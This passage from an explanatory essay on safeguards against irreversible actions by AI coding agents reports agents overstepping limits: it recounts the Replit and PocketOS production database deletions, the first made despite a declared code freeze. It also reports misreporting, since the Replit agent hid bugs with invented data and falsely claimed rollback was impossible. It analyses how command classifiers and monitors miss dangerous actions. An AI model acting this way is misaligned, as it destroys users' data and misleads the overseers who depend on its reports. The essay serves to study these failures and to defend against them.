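With this monitor, false measurements cause a visible loss of performance instead of a hidden safety failure. That is a good tradeoff if the fallback only balances traffic less efficiently, but it would be a bad one for a fighter aircraft, because pilots might switch off the system after a single false recovery. As with the robotaxi, the fallback also has to be safe in every candidate state.

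A system can also look for a safe action without handing over control. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, designed a filter that accounts for every state consistent with the readings, and demonstrated it on a simple vehicle. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. Both are pre-execution checks, and neither can find a safe action if one possible state requires the vehicle to turn left and another requires it to turn right.

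## Software agents that can issue irreversible commands

The attacked radio network took 16 steps to become overloaded, so a monitor with accurate readings would have had time to act, but a software agent can do all its damage in one step. Such an agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and use other companies' services. It may work for weeks without causing harm while a monitor records every command correctly. If the next command deletes the only copy of a database, the monitor's readings will show a problem only after the data are gone.

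### The Replit incident of July 2025

Replit is an online service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used it to build an application for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he was pleased with a prototype he had built in a few hours. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then found that it had deleted his production database, the one that holds an application's live data.

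The database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system could enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because development and live use shared one database. Lemkin had assumed each had its own. In SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing.

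Fortune (2025) and others reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an apology that described the deletion as a panicked reaction. The apology is weak evidence of the real cause, because the agent's answers were unreliable. The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 19 July Lemkin found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent, however, had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

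The fallback could undo the deletion, so the failure was not total. Lemkin still nearly gave up on the data, because his information about the fallback came from the primary controller. Whoever has to start a fallback needs to know, from a source other than the primary controller, whether it works.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr objected that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze. The separate databases offer stronger protection because they prevent the agent from issuing the dangerous command. In Replit's current documentation, *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy.

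The agent's work can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an application, Replit copies any structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent has removed a column, publishing deletes that column and its data from the production database. Replit flags such changes, offers a test on a copy of the live data, and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard depends on the user understanding the warning.

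### A nine-second deletion in April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026.

The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold both the live data and the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping them reconstruct bookings from payment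 histories, calendars and emails.

The deletion took a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had used an access token with permission for everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project or environment. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but when a program requested the deletion, the volume was deleted at once.

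Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported. Until then, PocketOS could not restore the data itself. A backup makes a state recoverable only if someone knows about it and can use it in time.

### How a slow process can fail at the first step

A car's controller may make 20 steering decisions a second, each moving the car a few centimetres. An agent may issue only one command a minute, but that command can use up the whole safety margin. The time between commands doesn't help a reactive monitor, because a database the agent is about to delete looks the same as one it will leave alone.

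Other commands can be just as final. A payment may reach someone who will not return it. A company can take down a customer list that its agent has published, but cannot make people forget what they have read. The sender loses control of an email once it reaches the recipient. In each case, no fallback can undo the first step, so the single-decision condition fails.

Rare mistakes add up when an agent issues many commands. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each action has a probability of 1 in 100,000 of being an irreversible destructive command, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in 10,000 actions is

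$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

An agent that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 actions a week. If each action independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a destructive command, the chance of at least one in that week is about 9.5%. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards does not lower this chance. It can stop the agent before a second destructive command, but the first has already taken effect.

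An independent pre-execution check that catches 99% of destructive commands lowers the probability that one gets through to 1 in 10 million per action, or about 0.1% over 10,000 actions. If 100 agents with this check each take 10,000 actions in a week, the chance that at least one destructive command gets through is 9.5%, the same as for one agent without the check.

The check must also make different mistakes from the agent. Suppose half of the destructive commands come from mistaking live data for test data, and the check makes the same mistake every time. If it catches 99% of the other half, it catches only 49.5% overall, and the chance that at least one destructive command gets through in 10,000 actions is still about 4.9%.

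### Checking commands before they run

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a check of this kind called auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions it examines. Reading and searching files needs no check because neither changes anything. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a separate call to a language model that decides whether each action may run.

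The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first blocked.

On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate of the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

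At those rates, the full check would wrongly block about 40 of the 10,000 actions in the hypothetical example, where only one action in 100,000 is destructive on average. A person who had to review every block would probably soon stop paying attention. Claude Code therefore lets a blocked agent look for a safer way to do the task, and asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

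In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to clean up a set of proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A rule about stopping distances does not have this problem, because the distance a vehicle needs to stop does not depend on the driver's intentions.

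The check also needs to know the current state of the system. The request that deleted the PocketOS data identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which does not show whether the contents are live. The check has to look this up or block every deletion. Anthropic has since given its classifier some information of this kind, such as a list of changed files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

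The older alternative is to ask the user to approve each command, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

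Applying these catch rates to the hypothetical agent gives a rough comparison:

| Safeguard | Destructive commands caught | Chance of at least one getting through in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log monitor | None | 9.5% |
| Human testers | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | 1.7% |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | 1.1% |
| Hypothetical check | 99% | 0.1% |

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between their tasks may explain part of the gap.

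Attackers can also look for commands that a check misses. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice works best if such reviews are rare, given how quickly the testers' attention faded.

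### Making actions reversible

The second repair leaves the command available but limits the damage it can do. If the fallback can restore a recent snapshot, a command that would have destroyed the data causes an interruption instead, and a monitor that detects the command afterwards becomes useful again.

Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those requested by programs. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Someone must notice a mistaken deletion within those 48 hours to reverse it. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday, so a hold that began that afternoon would have ended on Sunday. That is long enough for a live database, whose loss customers notice immediately, but too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the month.

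Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history of the production database that lets a user restore it to any second within the past seven days. Customers on the more expensive plans can extend this window to 28 days, and anyone can shorten it to six hours or switch the history off. Replit charges for storing the history, which grows with the length of the window and the amount of data that changes. Daily backups usually cost less, but a restored backup can be missing up to a day of data, or more if the database was inactive and Replit skipped a backup.

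Restoring a database can also destroy data. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list at 9:00 and somebody notices at 15:00. Restoring the whole database to 8:59 corrects the prices but deletes six hours of customers' orders. Replit warns that after such a restore, the user can go back to an even earlier point but can't return to a later one. The fallback is then an irreversible command too, and like the robotaxi's pull-over, it needs a check before it starts.

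A backup may also fail when needed. In October 2026 the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge* disappeared weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error. Either way, the backup system had failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

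Staging delays changes until somebody has reviewed them together. Railway can collect an agent's changes into one list, and they take effect only when the user deploys them. The review slows the work down, and the user may approve the list out of habit. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people read such lists more carefully than single requests. However, some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different one.

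A spending limit reduces how much money an agent can lose in a single payment. Suppose an agent can draw on an account with \$10,000. Without a limit, one payment can empty it. If the bank caps each payment at \$50 and a person reviews the account after every 20 payments, the agent can lose at most \$1,000 between reviews. However, a legitimate \$400 purchase has to wait for approval. The limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

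Restoring a snapshot does not reverse commands that have already been sent outside the system. AI Engineer (2025) gives the example of a program that charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. When the program restarts, it finds a saved record of the charge and retries only the receipt. If that record is lost, the program may charge the customer again, unless the payment service recognises the repeated request. Restoring a database to a point before the payment can delete this record, so an attempt to undo a mistake may cause a second payment.

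### Christiano's low-stakes situations

A similar condition appears in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. He introduced the idea to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare catastrophes. If the stakes are low, developers can collect data on the system's mistakes and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

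His formal version uses three quantities. The most that one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, if all later decisions are good ones, is $\rho$. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of a mistake, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people intend, within a constant multiple of

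$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose one decision can cost at most \$2 and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions. The system can then lose up to \$100 before it improves. With the constant set to 1, the bound is \$10,000 over 10,000 decisions, or \$1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is \$100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Standard theory guarantees a bound of this form only for convex training problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Neural network training is not convex, but Christiano argues that a similar bound is reasonable to expect.

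The product $\rho k$ resembles the threshold $(d+1)L$ from the first section because both multiply the damage per decision by the number of decisions before a correction takes effect. Christiano's correction is to retrain the controller, while runtime assurance replaces it with a fallback.

A situation can meet either condition without the other. If an agent permanently deletes a file nobody needs, the loss is irreversible, but the situation may still be low-stakes. The PocketOS data was recovered, but the deletion was not low-stakes, because the company's customers spent days without their bookings. An agent that can destroy a company's only database meets neither condition. Retraining the agent afterwards would protect other companies but would not restore the database.

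Christiano also warns that a situation can become dangerous even if every decision is low-stakes. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, things can get worse in many small steps, none of which looks alarming. Suppose an agent enters one wrong discount a day in a database with a seven-day history, and the accountants check the discounts every 30 days. Each mistake is small and can be reversed for a week. But when the accountants find the problem, restoring the oldest available version would still leave 23 of the 30 errors in place.
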